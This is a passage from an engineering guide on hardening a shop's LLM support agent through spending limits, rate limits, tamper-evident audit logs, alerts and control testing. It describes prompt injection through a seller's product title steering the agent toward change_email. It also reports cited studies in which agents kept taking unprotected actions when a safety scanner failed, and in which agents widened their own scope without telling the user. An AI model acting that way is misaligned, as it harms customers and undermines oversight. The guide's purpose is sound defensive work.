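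Nobody had injected any instructions, so an attacker would need only to make the scanner unavailable, for instance by using up a request quota that several programs share. Telling the model that a check had failed was not enough to prevent this behavior. In a follow-up experiment, agents kept planning unprotected actions in 68 runs after receiving genuine evidence of the failure.

The models were mostly older or smaller ones, such as GPT-4o mini, and their results varied widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs with a targeted fault. The agents also skipped protections in a third of the runs without any fault, so failures made an existing weakness worse. Checking the requirement in code at the moment of the action eliminated both problems, with no losses in 576 runs, compared with 97 in 288 runs without the check. The researchers acknowledge that a correct check should produce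 exactly this result. The check covers only actions that pass through it.

For the shop, this means putting each safeguard inside the tool that needs it and refusing the action when the safeguard is unavailable. If issue_refund can't read the record of earlier refunds, it must refuse the refund rather than proceed as if there had been none. If the service that emails confirmation codes is down, change_email must leave the address unchanged until the service is back.

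A refusal should also include a permitted alternative. Agents using GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks safely when the check only blocked them, and 21 of 33 when it also explained which safe steps remained. When issue_refund rejects a call, its error message can direct the model to offer Ana the refund queue or the form on the website.

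## Setting rate limits and spending limits by user tier

Step limits and deadlines cap a single turn, but a customer can start another turn as soon as one ends, and a script can do so all night. The shop also needs to limit how much each customer can use over hours and days, and how much all customers can use together.

### Why counting requests fails

A rate limit usually counts requests, such as 30 messages an hour. This works for an ordinary website, where most pages cost about the same to serve. With an agent, one message can lead to a single model call or to dozens. By the turn-cost formula, a message that leads to 60 calls uses 135 times as many input tokens as one that leads to the typical four calls.

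Real traffic varies almost as much. *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (Khan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) analysed a day of requests to Microsoft's Copilot from 34 applications. Answering a user took an average of 5,132 tokens when it needed one model call and 565,663 when it needed more than 50, about 110 times as many. Such long chains made up less than 0.01% of requests. The shop's step limit prevents them, but a turn with twelve calls still reads 135,000 tokens, compared with 3,000 for a greeting that needs one call.

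| Limit on | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | A script that sends messages quickly | A few very expensive turns |
| Tokens | Long turns and long messages | Price differences between input, output and cached tokens |
| Money | Any expensive mix of the above | Cheap actions that do harm, such as guessing a code |
| Concurrent turns | One user taking up the shop's capacity | Steady use all day |
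| Sensitive actions | Repeated refunds, codes or lookups | Ordinary chat that costs a lot |

A spending limit is the best main limit for the shop because it tracks the bill. A request limit, such as 20 messages a minute, is still useful as a first check because the program can apply it before doing any work.

### The token bucket

A token bucket is a rate limiter whose allowance refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. The "tokens" in its name are not text tokens, so this section calls them credits. One credit equals the price of one uncached input token, which is $3 per million tokens in the running example. An output token, at $15 per million, uses five credits, and a cached input token, at a tenth of the input price, uses a tenth of a credit. The examples below count only uncached input.

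For each user, the program stores a balance b and the time it last updated that balance. When a message arrives Δt hours later, it calculates

b ← min(C, b + rΔt),

where C is the bucket's capacity and r is the number of credits it gains per hour. If b covers the cost of the turn, the program subtracts the cost and starts. Otherwise the user has to wait.

Suppose Ana's bucket has a capacity of 420,000 credits, refills at 210,000 an hour, and holds 210,000 when she leaves at 10:00. If she returns at 10:20, it has gained 70,000 and holds 280,000. If she returns at noon, two hours of refill would bring it to 630,000, but it stops filling at 420,000.

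A simpler design gives each user a fixed allowance that resets every hour. If the allowance is 30 turns, a script can use 30 at 10:59 and another 30 at 11:00. A token bucket prevents this because it refills gradually.

### Three tiers for the shop

The shop can set the lowest rate and spending limits for anonymous visitors, higher limits for signed-in customers, and the highest for business customers who pay for an annual plan, because it knows more about each group than the one before.

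| | Anonymous | Signed-in | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | search_help | All five | All five |
| Capacity in credits | 60,000 | 420,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Refill per hour | 30,000 | 210,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Model calls per turn | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Turns at once | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Highest cost per user in a day | $2.34 | $16.38 | $81.90 |

A typical turn costs 21,000 credits, so a signed-in customer with a full bucket can afford 20 turns at once and ten more as the bucket refills over the next hour, or 30 in the first hour. A typical conversation of six turns uses 126,000 credits, less than a third of the bucket. The most a customer can spend in a day is the full bucket plus 24 hours of refill:

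420,000 + 24 × 210,000 = 5,460,000 credits, or $16.38.

The limit on concurrent turns protects other customers. If an average turn takes ten seconds, about 14 of the shop's 120,000 daily turns are running at any moment. One user who sent 100 messages at once would multiply that load by eight. The shop also needs a limit on the total number of turns in progress. *Agent libOS* (2026) and similar systems budget many resources this way, but a simple gate is enough here. The gate in *HiveMind* (2026) admits a request only while the number in progress is below a maximum and makes the rest wait.

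### Reserving the cost of a turn

The program can't know what a turn will cost until it ends, so it applies Chen and colleagues' reservation method to the whole turn, setting aside the cost of the longest one permitted. For the signed-in tier, that is 66,000 credits, the cost of eight model calls:

1. Ana has 100,000 credits and sends a message from each of two browser tabs.
2. The first turn reserves 66,000, which leaves 34,000.
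3. The second turn also needs 66,000, so it waits.
4. The first turn takes four model calls and costs 21,000. The program returns 45,000, and the balance rises to 79,000.
5. The second turn reserves 66,000 and starts.

Without the reservation, both turns would have started on the same 100,000 credits and could have cost 132,000 together.

Unusually long tool results can push an eight-call turn above 66,000 credits, so the program still checks the remaining budget before each model call. But it should not rely on that check alone to enforce a customer's allowance, because if the check stopped a turn partway, the shop would pay for the calls already made and Ana would get no answer. Khan and colleagues found that limits that ignore which calls belong to the same interaction can waste over 30,000 tokens when they interrupt it.

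Reserving credits gives the customer fewer turns and longer waits. Ana can't start a turn with fewer than 66,000 credits, so she gets 27 typical turns in the first hour instead of 30. If her bucket is empty, she waits 19 minutes for her next turn instead of six.

The program must check the balance and subtract the reservation in a single database operation, or two servers may both approve a turn on the same credits. *Token Budgets*, by the independent researcher Khan (2026), tested this fault by having several agents draw on one budget at the same time. A counter without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, while a properly locked counter never did. The paper also collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, but these don't show how common overruns are, because they come only from projects where someone reported one.

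The same study shows that costs are hard to estimate in advance. Its default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. The shop reserves about three times the cost of a typical turn, which is acceptable because it returns the excess within seconds. Costs are harder to estimate for reasoning models because providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover, so the shop should also set the provider's separate limit on reasoning.

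Sometimes a server crashes and leaves no record of how much a turn used. *Agent libOS* charges the full reservation if it has no better measurement. This is sensible for the shop's own budget, but Ana shouldn't lose credits because the shop's server crashed. The program can return her credits after two minutes, unless her turns keep crashing the server.

### A global cap on spending

Per-user limits don't protect the shop from someone with many accounts. A thousand fake accounts in the signed-in tier could cost 1,000 × $16.38 = $16,380 a day, more than twice the $7,560 the shop normally spends on all users. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls this kind of attack "denial of wallet" because it exhausts the victim's money rather than its servers.

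The attack might not trip the circuit breaker on spending. If spread evenly over the day, it would add about $11 a minute to the usual $5, and the total of $16 is well below the breaker's threshold of $50. Smaller buckets would help only a little. An account limited to 60 typical turns a day would cost at most $3.78 a day, but an attacker with about 4,300 accounts could still do the same damage.

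The shop therefore needs a global cap. A cap of $15,000 a day, for example, covers about twice the normal traffic, and the shop can raise it before a big sale. But if all users share a single cap, the attacker needs only about 455 fake accounts to use up the $7,440 between normal spending and the cap, after which the agent stops working for everyone.

Dividing the cap into separate pools solves most of this:

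| Pool | Daily cap |
|---|---|
| Anonymous visitors | $1,000 |
| Signed-in accounts with no delivered order | $1,500 |
| Signed-in accounts with a delivered order | $10,000 |
| Paying customers | $2,500 |

The thousand fake accounts can now spend a total of $1,500. They can still shut out genuine new customers, but Ana can continue her conversation about her lamp if she has ordered before. The attacker would have to buy something with every account to reach the larger pool.

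When a pool runs out, the page can offer the help pages and the ordinary cancellation and refund forms. OWASP recommends this kind of graceful degradation, along with limits on the number of queued actions. If the shop switches to a cheaper model instead, that model should have only the two read-only tools, because Mellafe Zuvic's test suggests that it would be easier to mislead.

### What to count against

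Each limit has to be tied to an identifier, and an attacker will look for one that is easy to change.

| Counted against | Suitable for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verified account | Turns, refunds and lookups by signed-in customers | An attacker can open more accounts |
| Target account | Recovery attempts and wrong codes | An attacker can use up the owner's attempts |
| Device, identified by a cookie | Anonymous visitors | Deleting the cookie creates a "new" device |
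| Network address | Many accounts run from one place | Innocent people share addresses, and attackers can rent many |

When the person asking isn't signed in, as in account recovery, the program has to count attempts against the target account as well as against each device. Otherwise, a stranger could get around the device limits by trying to get into one account from a hundred devices.

Limits per network address should be generous, because an office or a mobile network can put hundreds of customers behind one address, and a limit designed for one person would block them all. The shop might allow each address 50 times the limit for an anonymous user, and above that ask users to sign in instead of refusing service.

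The program converts each identifier to a standard form before counting. Otherwise it may count ana@example.com, Ana@example.com and ana+1@example.com as three people, although many mail services deliver all three to the same mailbox. Phone numbers need one international format. A home connection with IPv6 often has 2⁶⁴ addresses, so the program should count usage by the first half of the address, which is the same for all of them.

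The shop must use these standard forms only for counting. Some mail services treat similar spellings as different mailboxes, so the shop must not send codes to the converted address or use it to decide who owns an account.

Several limits may apply to a turn at once. The program should start the turn only if every relevant bucket has enough credits, and then take credits from all of them in one operation.

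### Limits on sensitive actions

Some of the most harmful requests cost almost nothing. Checking a verification code involves no model call, so a spending limit won't stop someone from guessing codes. These requests need their own counters, in addition to the refund caps and fresh authentication the shop already requires.

| Action | Starting limit | Counted against |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verification codes | 5 a day | Target account |
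| Codes sent | 3 an hour | Destination address or number |
| Different order numbers requested | 20 a day | Verified account |
| Changes of email address | 2 a month | Verified account |

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so five guesses give an attacker a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting into one account. But the shop has 200,000 customers, and an attacker who makes five guesses against each of them has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one account without exceeding the limit on any of them. The shop therefore also has to count wrong codes per device, per network address and in total, and alert an employee when the total rises far above normal.

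When an account reaches the limit on wrong codes, the system should temporarily stop accepting codes for it but not lock the account. If five wrong codes locked a user out, anyone who knew the user's email address could keep them out by entering five wrong codes every day. The user should still be able to sign in with a password or recover the account through a slower method.

Sending codes can cost money too. DigiCert's *Unrestricted Resource Consumption in APIs* describes a hypothetical script that triggers thousands of paid text messages through a "forgot password" feature. At an assumed five cents each, 10,000 messages would cost the shop $500. A limit per phone number doesn't help if the script uses a different number each time, so text messages need a daily ceiling as well.

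The limit on order numbers counts each number once, because a worried customer may ask about the same parcel ten times. It also counts numbers for which get_order finds nothing. Ana's credential already keeps her from reading other people's orders, but 20 failed lookups are a good sign that someone is guessing. If a developer broke the filter, the limit would also keep a single account from reading more than 20 strangers' orders a day. A business account needs a higher limit, based on how many orders its branches usually check.

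### Limits set by the model provider

The shop's traffic also has to stay within its provider's limits. The provider applies these to the shop as a whole, so a script's requests count the same as Ana's.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket with separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. Anthropic estimates a request's input tokens at the start and corrects the estimate as the request runs. It counts output tokens as the model produces them, and tokens read from the cache usually don't count. For its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest standard limits are 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute. The shop averages 333 model calls and 1.75 million input tokens a minute. Without caching, it would use 8% of the request limit and 88% of the input token limit, so a dashboard that showed only requests would hide how close the shop was to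 its token limit.

Anthropic also caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, and arranges other limits individually. The shop's $7,560 a day comes to about $227,000 in a 30-day month, which is over the highest standard cap. Caching at the prices used earlier would reduce the monthly total to about $116,000, but the thousand fake accounts could use up the remaining $84,000 in a little over five days. The agent would then stop for every customer until the next month unless the shop obtained a higher limit. Reaching the spending cap returns the same error code as an ordinary rate limit, 429, but retrying doesn't help, so the program must tell the two apart.

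OpenAI has three paid tiers, called Build, Launch and Grow, and applies its limits to organisations and projects rather than to individual users. It counts the maximum output a developer requests towards the limit, even if the model writes less, so setting the maximum needlessly high uses up the limit. OpenAI can also refuse traffic that grows too fast. Above 1 million input tokens a minute, it advises increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, which a shop could exceed when a sale opens. To protect against misuse, OpenAI tells developers to set a limit for each user, with a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

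A provider's spending limit is a useful backup for the global cap but shouldn't replace it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which only send a notification, from hard limits, which stop traffic. Hard limits take effect with a delay, so spending can go slightly over. A customer on OpenAI's forum reported in *Project limits not being respected* that project limits had at one point become notifications only, which OpenAI's support confirmed. Hard limits are available now, but the shop has to turn them on and should test them with a small amount before relying on them.

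### Sharing capacity fairly

Fixed limits refuse requests even when the system has spare capacity. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao et al., 2024) measured this waste on a server that ran its own model. With a limit of five requests a minute per client, the server produced about 340 output tokens a second, compared with 779 without the limit. Higher limits recovered most of the lost output, but heavy clients then slowed everyone down.

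The Virtual Token Counter, an alternative to request rate limits, keeps a running total of the tokens processed for each client, with output tokens weighted more heavily. Whenever the server has room, it takes the next request from the client with the lowest total. When an idle client returns, its total starts near the others', so it can't build up priority by waiting. If the other clients have nothing to run, one client can use all the capacity. For paid tiers, the scheduler divides each client's total by a weight, so a client with twice the weight receives twice the service.

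Tokens are an imperfect measure of what a client receives. *Equinox* (2025) points out that equal token counts can use very different amounts of time and hardware, and keeps separate counters for users and resources. With agents, delays also build up over a turn's successive model calls. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures slowdown, which is the total time an agent's model calls take on a shared system, including waiting, divided by the time they would take alone. A 20-second wait gives a five-second task a slowdown of 5, but a 60-second task a slowdown of 1.33.

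The Duru scheduler adjusts each agent's slowdown for how busy the system is and gives priority to the agents that have fallen furthest behind. It reduced the adjusted slowdown at the 99th percentile, where the worst-served agents are, by an average of 44.4%. Its throughput was 92% to 127% of that of the systems it was compared with, so fairness sacrificed little throughput in these tests. However, the workloads included coding agents with far longer tasks than a shop's agent would handle.

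None of these schedulers limits spending. The shop pays by the token, so unused capacity costs nothing, and a scheduler that eventually serves everyone would also serve the thousand fake accounts. Khan and colleagues similarly object that the Virtual Token Counter gives an abusive client the same service as an honest one. Fair scheduling helps when the shop nears the provider's limit on tokens per minute. The program can then finish turns already started and choose the next one from the customer who has used the fewest credits in the past hour, giving paying customers a higher weight.

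### Customers who need more than the limit

Heavy use is often legitimate. In the Copilot data, 99% of users sent fewer than 100 requests a minute, but the busiest sent up to about 10,000, and normal use varied widely between applications. Khan and colleagues warn that a fixed limit may flag many such users as abusive when they simply work differently. The shop's heaviest users are often the ones who most need support, and might include a customer whose wedding order is missing, a family sharing an account, or someone who sends many short messages.

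The shop should therefore run its limits for a few weeks without enforcing them and see which users they would have stopped. A limit that affects one conversation in 1,000 would interrupt 20 a day, few enough for an employee to read. If most of those conversations are from honest users, the limit is too low.

Another 30 typical turns cost the shop only $1.89, which is probably less than it pays for five minutes of an employee's time and much less than it loses when a customer leaves. FairServe, Khan and colleagues' system, restricts users only when the servers are overloaded. The shop can similarly let customers with a delivered order exceed their personal allowance as long as the day's spending is normal. It should not relax the limits on wrong codes or order lookups, because those actions are no safer on a quiet day.

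Ana also has little control over how many credits a turn uses. A slow payment service or a seller's planted instruction can raise a question's usage from 21,000 credits to 66,000, and six questions that size would nearly empty her bucket. The program should return the extra credits when a tool failed or the classifier flagged a tool result. If she still runs out, the page should show when she can continue, keep her conversation open, and offer the order page and a way to reach an employee.

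## Keeping an audit log that cannot be altered unnoticed

Limits and permissions act while a turn is running, but the shop may later have to establish what happened. Suppose Ana writes in March that she never asked to cancel her lamp. She may have forgotten, a seller's text may have misled the model, or an employee may have cancelled the order. An audit log records who asked for what, what the agent did, and what the system allowed or refused, which should let the shop tell these cases apart. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists the lack of such evidence among the threats to an agent, under the name "repudiation". The log can settle a dispute only if nobody, including the shop's staff, could have changed it without leaving a trace.

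### What each record needs

| Field | Example from Ana's refund | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 10:04:07 UTC, entry 212,406 | Shows the order of events and any missing entry |
| User, agent and session | Ana's customer code, the support agent, the session number | Shows who asked and through what |
| Model and prompt version | Exact model release; fingerprint of the instructions and tool descriptions | Finds every turn that ran under a faulty version |
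| Tool and arguments | issue_refund, lamp, reason "cancelled" | Shows exactly what the model asked for |
| Source of each argument | Item from a get_order result, reason from Ana's message | Separates her request from a seller's text |
| Permission decision | Allowed under refund rule 14, after her click on "Refund €39" | Shows who approved this action |
| Result | €39 paid, with the payment service's reference | Shows whether it happened |

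The log should include refused calls too, since a run of refused change_email calls may be the first sign of a hostile product title.

Ordinary code fills in an argument's source by comparing the argument's value with Ana's messages and earlier tool results. It should not accept a source stated in the retrieved text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that produced it fixed this weakness. A match still shows only where a value appeared, and the same value may appear in two places.

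The log entry for a permission decision needs more than a note that someone agreed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the authorization server never issued a matching permission. The confirmation proves only that the chat interface registered a click under someone's account. In the shop, the server that receives Ana's click should therefore record the approval, with the item, the amount and the card. Zhao also criticises an IETF draft on agent identity whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient.

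### Why ordinary traces are not enough

Many companies already trace their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that records the steps of a request as timed entries called spans. It has conventions for generative AI, including model calls and tool calls. According to Shah and Kathrotia, these spans record timestamps, component roles and tool-call identifiers, but not how far the system trusts the source of a text or how many times an agent has used an approval.

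Shah and Kathrotia tested the difference on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a fault such as a reused approval. Checks based on OpenTelemetry spans found 23.3% of the faults and flagged 35.0% of the harmless runs. Checks based on the researchers' own records found 98.3% of the faults and flagged no harmless runs. The researchers chose the faults and designed the records to expose them, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a shop would encounter such faults. But they show that certain faults are nearly impossible to detect without the fields missing from the spans.

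The shop can add its audit fields to the spans and use the spans for debugging, but it needs a separate audit log. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of requests. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds that such tools assume the operator is cooperative and can change the logs.

### Why the tool gateway writes the log

The checks on tool calls belong in a tool gateway, a separate service between the program that runs the agent and the services that hold orders and payments. The gateway is also the right place to write the log, because every call has to pass through it. The model is not reliable enough to keep the log, since none of the agents that widened their own scope in the hotel trials told the user. The program that runs the agent is not reliable enough either.

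*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) added a hash chain, which is meant to reveal changes to a log, to the program behind a coding agent, then made the program write false records. The program left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 because nobody had changed the records after the program wrote them. Another coding agent, SWE-agent, lost information without any interference. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. With one model, replies went missing for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. *Hearsay* also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

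Their remedy is to have a separate process keep a second account. In their tests, this process logged the traffic between the program and the model and the processes the agent started, and the researchers checked each account against the other. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Reading a record without the second account worked much worse. In an earlier set of runs, the AI reader with the fewest false alarms spotted 49% of the altered records, and a panel of people spotted 37%. The tests covered only coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, but the method does not depend on coding.

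The shop's gateway is a second writer in this sense, and the payment service's own list of refunds is a third. A nightly job should check that every refund on that list has a log entry and that every logged refund is on the list. This also catches a new tool that bypasses the gateway. Zhao explains why the match is necessary. If the log of confirmations is complete, one refund without a confirmation disproves the claim that customers confirm every refund. Proving the claim requires evidence that no refund is missing from the log, and the log alone can't provide it because it doesn't show events that nobody recorded.

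For each call, the gateway writes an intent entry before it runs the tool and a result entry afterwards. Without the intent entry, a crash just after the payment would leave a refund that appears nowhere in the log. The result entry records whether the money went out. The shop treats an intent entry without a result like any other action with an unknown outcome.

The gateway must wait for the log store to confirm the intent entry before it runs the tool. If the store is down, the gateway blocks every tool except search_help, which handles no customer data. At an assumed five milliseconds per entry, the six entries in a typical turn add 30 milliseconds.

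### The hash chain

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of record rᵢ also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The first record uses a fixed starting value for h₀. To check the log, software recomputes each fingerprint from the record and the stored fingerprint before it.

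Suppose an employee approves a €390 refund for a friend and later changes the record to €39. The table shows three records, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original fingerprint | Employee edits r₂ | Employee also replaces h₂ | Employee also replaces h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁, order lookup | 7c1e | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| r₂, refund | 4a90 | Stored 4a90, recomputed b813 | b813, matches | b813, matches |
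| r₃, cancellation | d25b | Matches | Stored d25b, recomputed 06fe | 06fe, matches |

Editing the refund causes a mismatch at the second record. Replacing that record's fingerprint moves the mismatch to the third, because the third fingerprint depends on the second. The gateway has to write every record in one fixed form, with the same field order and number format, or an unchanged record could also cause a mismatch.

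Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last event, because there was no later event to check it against. Their complete system took about 48 microseconds per event, so speed is no reason to leave out the chain.

### Defending against a complete rewrite

In the last column of the table, every fingerprint matches, so the fraud is invisible. An employee with full access to the log can recompute all the fingerprints after the edit, which takes less than a minute for a day of the shop's records. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization service with a chained log and acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparison with a fingerprint stored somewhere else.

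The gateway should therefore produce a checkpoint every minute. It signs the latest fingerprint and sequence number and sends them to a place that the log's administrators cannot change, such as an outside timestamping service. An auditor who compares the log with the checkpoint will then see that the stored fingerprint, d25b, does not match the rewritten log's 06fe. The signature proves that the checkpoint came from the gateway, but only if the signing key is safe. Someone who stole the key could sign a new version, so the auditor also needs the outside copy. Changes can still go unnoticed if they affect only entries made after the last checkpoint, or about 250 tool calls at one checkpoint a minute. Someone who takes over the gateway can also write false entries from then on.

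Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. It complements the chain, which can reveal that a record has changed but can't restore the original. The shop should put the copy in an account that the log's administrators don't control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

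Some designs publish checkpoints on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events with a checkpoint every 100 events, or about $17 a day for the shop's 720,000 entries. In their tests, this was the only configuration that exposed an operator who kept two versions of a log, each internally consistent, but they did not test other outside checkpoints. They recommend the blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral record keeper. For internal audits they consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough, so the shop can do without the blockchain.

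A Merkle tree makes it possible to prove that one record is in the log without revealing the others. Suppose Ana's bank asks for proof about her refund:

1. At the end of the day, the log software computes one fingerprint for each tool call, covering its intent and result entries.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint, the root, remains.
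3. The shop sends the signed root to the outside service.
4. For Ana's refund, the shop gives the bank her two entries and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level.
5. The bank recomputes the path to the top and compares the result with the root.

The shop's 360,000 tool calls need 19 levels, because 2¹⁸ is only 262,144 and 2¹⁹ is 524,288, so the proof contains 19 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 608 bytes. With a plain chain, the bank would need every later record up to the next checkpoint, including other customers' records. The proof shows that the shop logged the refund that day and hasn't changed the record since, but not that the record was true.

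### How much to store

The log needs little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' entries take 512 bytes each, and Shah and Kathrotia's average 524 bytes. Even if the two entries for each call took 2 KB together, the shop's log would grow by 0.72 GB a day, or about 130 GB in six months.

The full contexts take more space. A typical turn makes four model calls, which read 21,000 tokens in total. At four bytes a token, the shop's 120,000 turns a day produce about 10 GB. The last context of each turn includes the earlier ones, so storing only that one reduces the total to 3.6 GB a day.

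Either amount is cheap to store. A better reason than cost to delete contexts early, perhaps after 30 days, is that they contain everything customers typed. The shop can keep the contexts of disputed turns longer.

### Privacy and deletion

A permanent log of customers' actions is a privacy risk. It also conflicts with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased in many cases.

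Redaction keeps the most dangerous data out of the log. *ClawGuard*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), replaces each secret it recognises with a marker naming its type. The shop can do the same when a customer types a card number into the chat. It must redact before computing the fingerprint, since redacting the entry later would break the chain. Pattern matching will miss a card number spelled out in words.

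Pseudonyms give the rest some protection, so the record holds a code in place of Ana's customer number. An ordinary hash would not hide the number, because anyone could hash all 200,000 customer numbers in under a second and see which one matched. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. The shop stores that key separately from the log. Pseudonymous data still counts as personal data under the GDPR, because the shop can link the code back to Ana.

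Deleting an encryption key can make a customer's entries unreadable without breaking the chain:

1. The shop creates a random key for Ana and stores it outside the log.
2. The gateway encrypts the private parts of her entries, such as arguments and results, with this key.
3. The chain covers a fingerprint of the encrypted text, along with the pseudonym, the tool, the decision and the time.
4. When Ana asks for erasure, the shop deletes her key and every backup of it.

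Deleting a customer's key makes their text unreadable even when the encrypted copy sits in write-once storage. The fingerprint should not cover the readable text, because someone could then use it to test guesses about a short value such as an email address. Each customer's key also has to be independent of the others. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the keys for individual events from a shared key, so an event remains recoverable after its own key is deleted, as long as the shared key exists.

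It is uncertain whether this satisfies erasure law. *aiAuthZ* states that erasure and an unbroken audit history can coexist, because the private contents become unrecoverable while the outcome of every decision stays provable. That is technically true, but Bindschaedler and colleagues write that legal compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can be linked to a person. The shop's log would still contain the pseudonym, tool names and times, and the exact times of someone's refunds may be easy to link to a bank statement. The shop should take legal advice before promising customers that deleting a key deletes their data.

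Real deletion is simpler when a retention period ends. The shop can start each day's log file with the last fingerprint from the day before. When the oldest file's retention period ends, the shop deletes it but keeps its final fingerprint, so all later files still pass the check. The write-once lock must expire on the same date, or the shop can't delete the file.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act contains the most specific logging duties, but they cover only AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Their providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the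 organisations that use such systems, according to the appliedAI Institute.

None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers. A high-risk system already in service on the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

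Annex III includes employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that looks up orders and issues refunds probably falls outside it. If the shop let the agent decide who may pay in instalments, it would have to check again whether Annex III covers the agent. The GDPR applies to the shop's log either way.

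Article 12 does not require hash chains or any other protection against tampering, and no finished standard specifies the details. Zhao reports that in September 2026 the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 was at its final draft and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format with mandatory fields, SHA-256 chaining and optional signatures. It is an internet draft that expires in February 2027, so engineers can use its fields but should expect them to change.

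### Using the log to raise alerts

A log is most useful when software searches it continuously. To catch a failure like the one in Meta's account recovery tool, the shop can run this query every five minutes:

```
SELECT log.time, log.customer
FROM audit_log AS log
WHERE log.action = 'send_reset_link'
  AND log.time > now() - interval '10 minutes'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
      SELECT 1 FROM contact_history AS c
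      WHERE c.customer = log.customer
        AND c.address_code = log.address_code
        AND c.added < log.time - interval '1 day'
        AND (c.removed IS NULL OR c.removed > log.time))
```

The query finds every reset link sent to an address that was added to the customer's account less than a day earlier or was never on it. It compares keyed codes, so the person who reads the alert sees no addresses. It uses the history of contacts instead of the current ones because an attacker who has taken over an account may have added a new address, which would look legitimate in the current list. A few honest customers will also trigger the alert by changing their address and forgetting their password on the same day, and an employee can check those cases by hand.

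The shop can add other alerts in the same way. The thresholds below are starting values.

| Pattern | Alert after | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reset link to an address not on file | 1 case | Missing or broken recovery check |
| Refund in the payment list but not in the log, or the reverse | 1 case | A call that bypassed the gateway, or a lost entry |
| Missing sequence number or failed chain check | 1 case | Tampering or a fault in the log software |
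| Refused change_email calls after the agent read the same product | 3 customers in an hour | Prompt injection in the product's text |
| Intent entries with no result after two minutes | 10 cases in an hour | A failing service |

A threshold of one is practical for events that should never happen, but not for the injection classifier's flags.

These queries depend on separate fields. In a test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for the safety check on a harmful action returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search by field returned only that one. The researchers planted the failures, wrote the queries and compared their system with plain text search, so a company with a good log database would see a smaller improvement. The shop still benefits from choosing its fields before an incident, because it can't add a missing one afterwards.

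### What a log cannot show

A logged approval doesn't prove that the person understood the request. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a log of system events misses. The shop can record that an employee had a refund request open for four seconds before approving it, but not whether the employee read it.

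The log also cannot show why the model acted. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their records because its form varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. More fundamentally, Shah and Kathrotia caution that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

If the shop still has the full context, it can get better evidence from an experiment. Suppose the agent called change_email after reading a product title. With all tools disconnected, an engineer can run the same context 50 times with the title and 50 times without it. If the model calls change_email in 30 runs with the title and in none without it, the title very probably caused the call. The experiment requires the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time Ana complains.

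## Testing whether the controls hold

The shop should look for failures before a customer complains, and the right test depends on the kind of control. To test a structural control, the tester replaces the model with a script that makes the worst tool calls an attacker could want. A probabilistic control depends on what the real model does, so the tester has to run the model many times and count the failures.

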